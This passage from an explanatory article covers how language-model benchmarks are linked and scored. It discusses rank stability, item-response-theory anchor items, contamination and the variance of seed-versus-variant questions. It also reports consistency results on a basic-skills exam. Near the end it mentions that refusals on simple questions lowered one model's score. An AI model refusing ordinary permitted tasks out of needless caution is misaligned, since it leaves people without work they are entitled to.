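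One way around this is to compare only rankings. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generate new questions about safety, factual accuracy and privacy for each run, with reference answers based on outside sources such as Wikipedia. They then measure how well the rankings from two runs agree:

stability = (1 + τ) / 2

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Two unrelated rankings have a stability of about 0.5. If every model scored 10 points lower on one run than on another, stability would still be 1, so high stability does not mean that scores from different runs are comparable.

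Deniz and colleagues also compared rankings on new safety questions with rankings from an older collection of nine safety tests. Across 24 models, τ was −0.016, or practically no agreement. The main cause was how the old tests were averaged, rather than inflated old scores. Seven of them measured whether models refuse harmful requests, while two measured whether their output contained harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670. The researchers point out that disagreement between an old and a new ranking does not by itself show whether the models or the benchmark caused it.

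The simplest solution is to run every model on each new draw and publish the results together. *Measuring what Matters* also advises makers of adapted benchmarks to report scores on both the original and the adapted version. But rerunning every model is expensive, and companies withdraw old models, which can make rerunning them impossible.

### How educational tests link different forms

Organisers of school and admissions tests have the same problem, because they can't reuse all the same questions every year. They often repeat some questions from one form of the test in the next. These shared questions, called anchor items, show how much of a difference in scores comes from the test takers and how much from the test.

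The calculation uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that put people and questions on one scale. Akın Arıkan and Cohen (2023), in *The Impact of Item Preknowledge on Scaling and Equating*, use a version in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = e^{a(θ − b)} / (1 + e^{a(θ − b)})

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates people above and below that difficulty. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%.

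The scale has no natural zero, so analysts often set the average ability of each group to zero. Suppose that the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0 in the first group's results and −0.5 in the second group's. The questions are the same, so the second group must be abler. Adding 0.5 to every ability and difficulty from the second form puts both forms on one scale. (If the difficulties are also more spread out in one group, the analyst has to rescale them as well.)

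Now suppose the anchor items leaked to some people in the second group. The items look even easier, with an average difficulty of −1.2, so the analyst adds 1.2 instead of 0.5. Everyone in the second group gets an ability estimate that is 0.7 too high, including people who never saw the leaked items.

Akın Arıkan and Cohen simulated such leaks in a test of 40 questions, 10 of them anchors. They varied how many anchors leaked and how much of the second group knew them in advance, from 5% to 60%. Those who did had a 90% chance of answering a leaked question correctly. When two anchors leaked to at most a tenth of the group, the linked scores were only slightly too high. In the worst case, they were too high by an average of 8.46 points out of 40.

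Anchor items can also change without a leak. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* lists school curriculum changes as a possible cause. Similarly, language model developers may add training data for one type of question, making some anchors easier than others.

### Linking tests for language models

Public questions make poor seeds for a reworked benchmark because newer models are more likely to have trained on them. Private questions would be safer, though they can leak too.

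Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models, though mostly for purposes other than correcting for contamination. Federiakin notes that scores from two versions of a popular Hugging Face leaderboard are not comparable, and proposes using BIG-Bench tasks, which appear in both, as anchors. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) cites work from the same year by Habba and colleagues on anchors that preserve a scale as a test changes.

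Tests can also share test takers instead of questions. This suits language models because they can take any number of tests. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same models answer every question in a benchmark, and their results put separately analysed parts of the benchmark on one scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to new questions. When the existing questions are too easy or too hard for a model, a program searches for new ones that the model gets right about half the time. A reference panel of other models then answers the new questions, and the panel's results place those questions on the existing scale.

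Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link whole benchmarks in this way. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula reduces ability to a single number, so it misses specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images.

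Evaluators could add a reworked benchmark to this scale as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. They would need several models tested on both it and other benchmarks, and those models would have to be clean. Suppose the shared models score 80% on the seeds because they trained on them, but would have scored 70% without contamination. They then score 70% on variants that are exactly as hard as the seeds. The link would make the variants look harder than the seeds and convert a 70% on them into an 80% on the old scale. This would restore the inflation that the new questions removed and raise even a clean model's score.

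Some adaptive tests skip this kind of link. Liu and colleagues predict each question's difficulty from features of a model's written reasoning, such as its length and how often the model backtracks. Every new question gets a difficulty score right away, but that score may not match how often other models answer the question correctly.

### More variants cannot replace more seeds

A program can make thousands of variants from a small benchmark, which makes the test look much larger than it is. If an evaluator uses n seeds with k variants each, the variance of the average score is

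variance = (between-seed variance) / n + (within-seed variance) / (nk)

Between-seed variance measures how much the model's average success rate differs from one seed to another, and within-seed variance measures how much its results differ among variants of the same seed. Additional variants reduce only the within-seed term.

If a model gets 80% of the questions right, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table gives the standard error, the square root of the variance of the average, for two ways of dividing that 0.16.

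| Seeds × variants | Questions | Standard error if 50% of the variance is between seeds (points) | If 15% is between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 × 4 | 400 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 × 50 | 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 × unlimited | Unlimited | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If half the variance is between seeds, 400 questions from 400 seeds give a more precise score than 5,000 questions from 100 seeds. Under the same assumptions, the standard error for one AIME year would never fall below 5.2 points, however many variants a program made from its 30 problems.

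The 15% column is closer to the results from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made up of groups of four similar questions. For the 12 best models, the correlation between results within a group was only 0.09 to 0.20. The correlation is probably higher for variants that differ only in their numbers.

The formula treats the seeds as a sample from a larger set of possible questions. *Measuring what Matters* treats benchmark questions in general the same way, but only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If an evaluator cares only about these particular seeds, the first term disappears and more variants can make the score as precise as desired. To measure a fall in accuracy or compare two models on the same questions, the evaluator should use the variances of the differences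 in the formula. These are often smaller, because a seed that is easy for one model tends to be easy for another.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Humanity's First Exam uses variants to measure how reliably models do simple tasks. Its 544 questions cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects in a picture or reversing a string of letters. They are grouped into 136 families, each with one seed question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues gave each question six times to each of 18 models.

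The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a score of 16 out of 16. By that standard, the five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

They calculated this from the six tries. If a model got c of the six right, the probability that four tries picked at random were all correct is

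C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct tries. With five correct tries out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions, so one slip in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to one third.

Average accuracy can differ greatly from this measure of consistency, the share of families in which a model gets all 16 answers right. For example, one hypothetical model always solves 96% of the families and always fails the rest, while another has a 96% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others. Both have an average accuracy of 96%, but the first gets all 16 answers right in 96% of families and the second in only about 52% (0.96¹⁶).

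A low consistency score can therefore come from questions a model never solves or from occasional slips on questions it usually solves. In Kelly and colleagues' results, each accounted for about half of the shortfall on average. Neither cause has to involve memorised questions. The questions were new, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting them, and the strongest models scored about the same on the seeds and variants. This supports the objection to Functional MATH's "reasoning gap", which also required a model to solve every version of a problem.

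The results also show that variants of equal difficulty are hard to write. Reviewers had checked that all four questions in one spatial reasoning family followed the same logic, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. The team removed families whose seeds people found too hard, then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

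Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the exam does not measure how reliable models are on ordinary questions. It also counts refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%, so part of its low score reflects caution rather than mistakes.

Requiring 16 correct answers would be demanding for people too. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the final seeds right. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes may be less random than this assumes, but the testers answered each seed once and never saw the variants, so their consistency is unknown.
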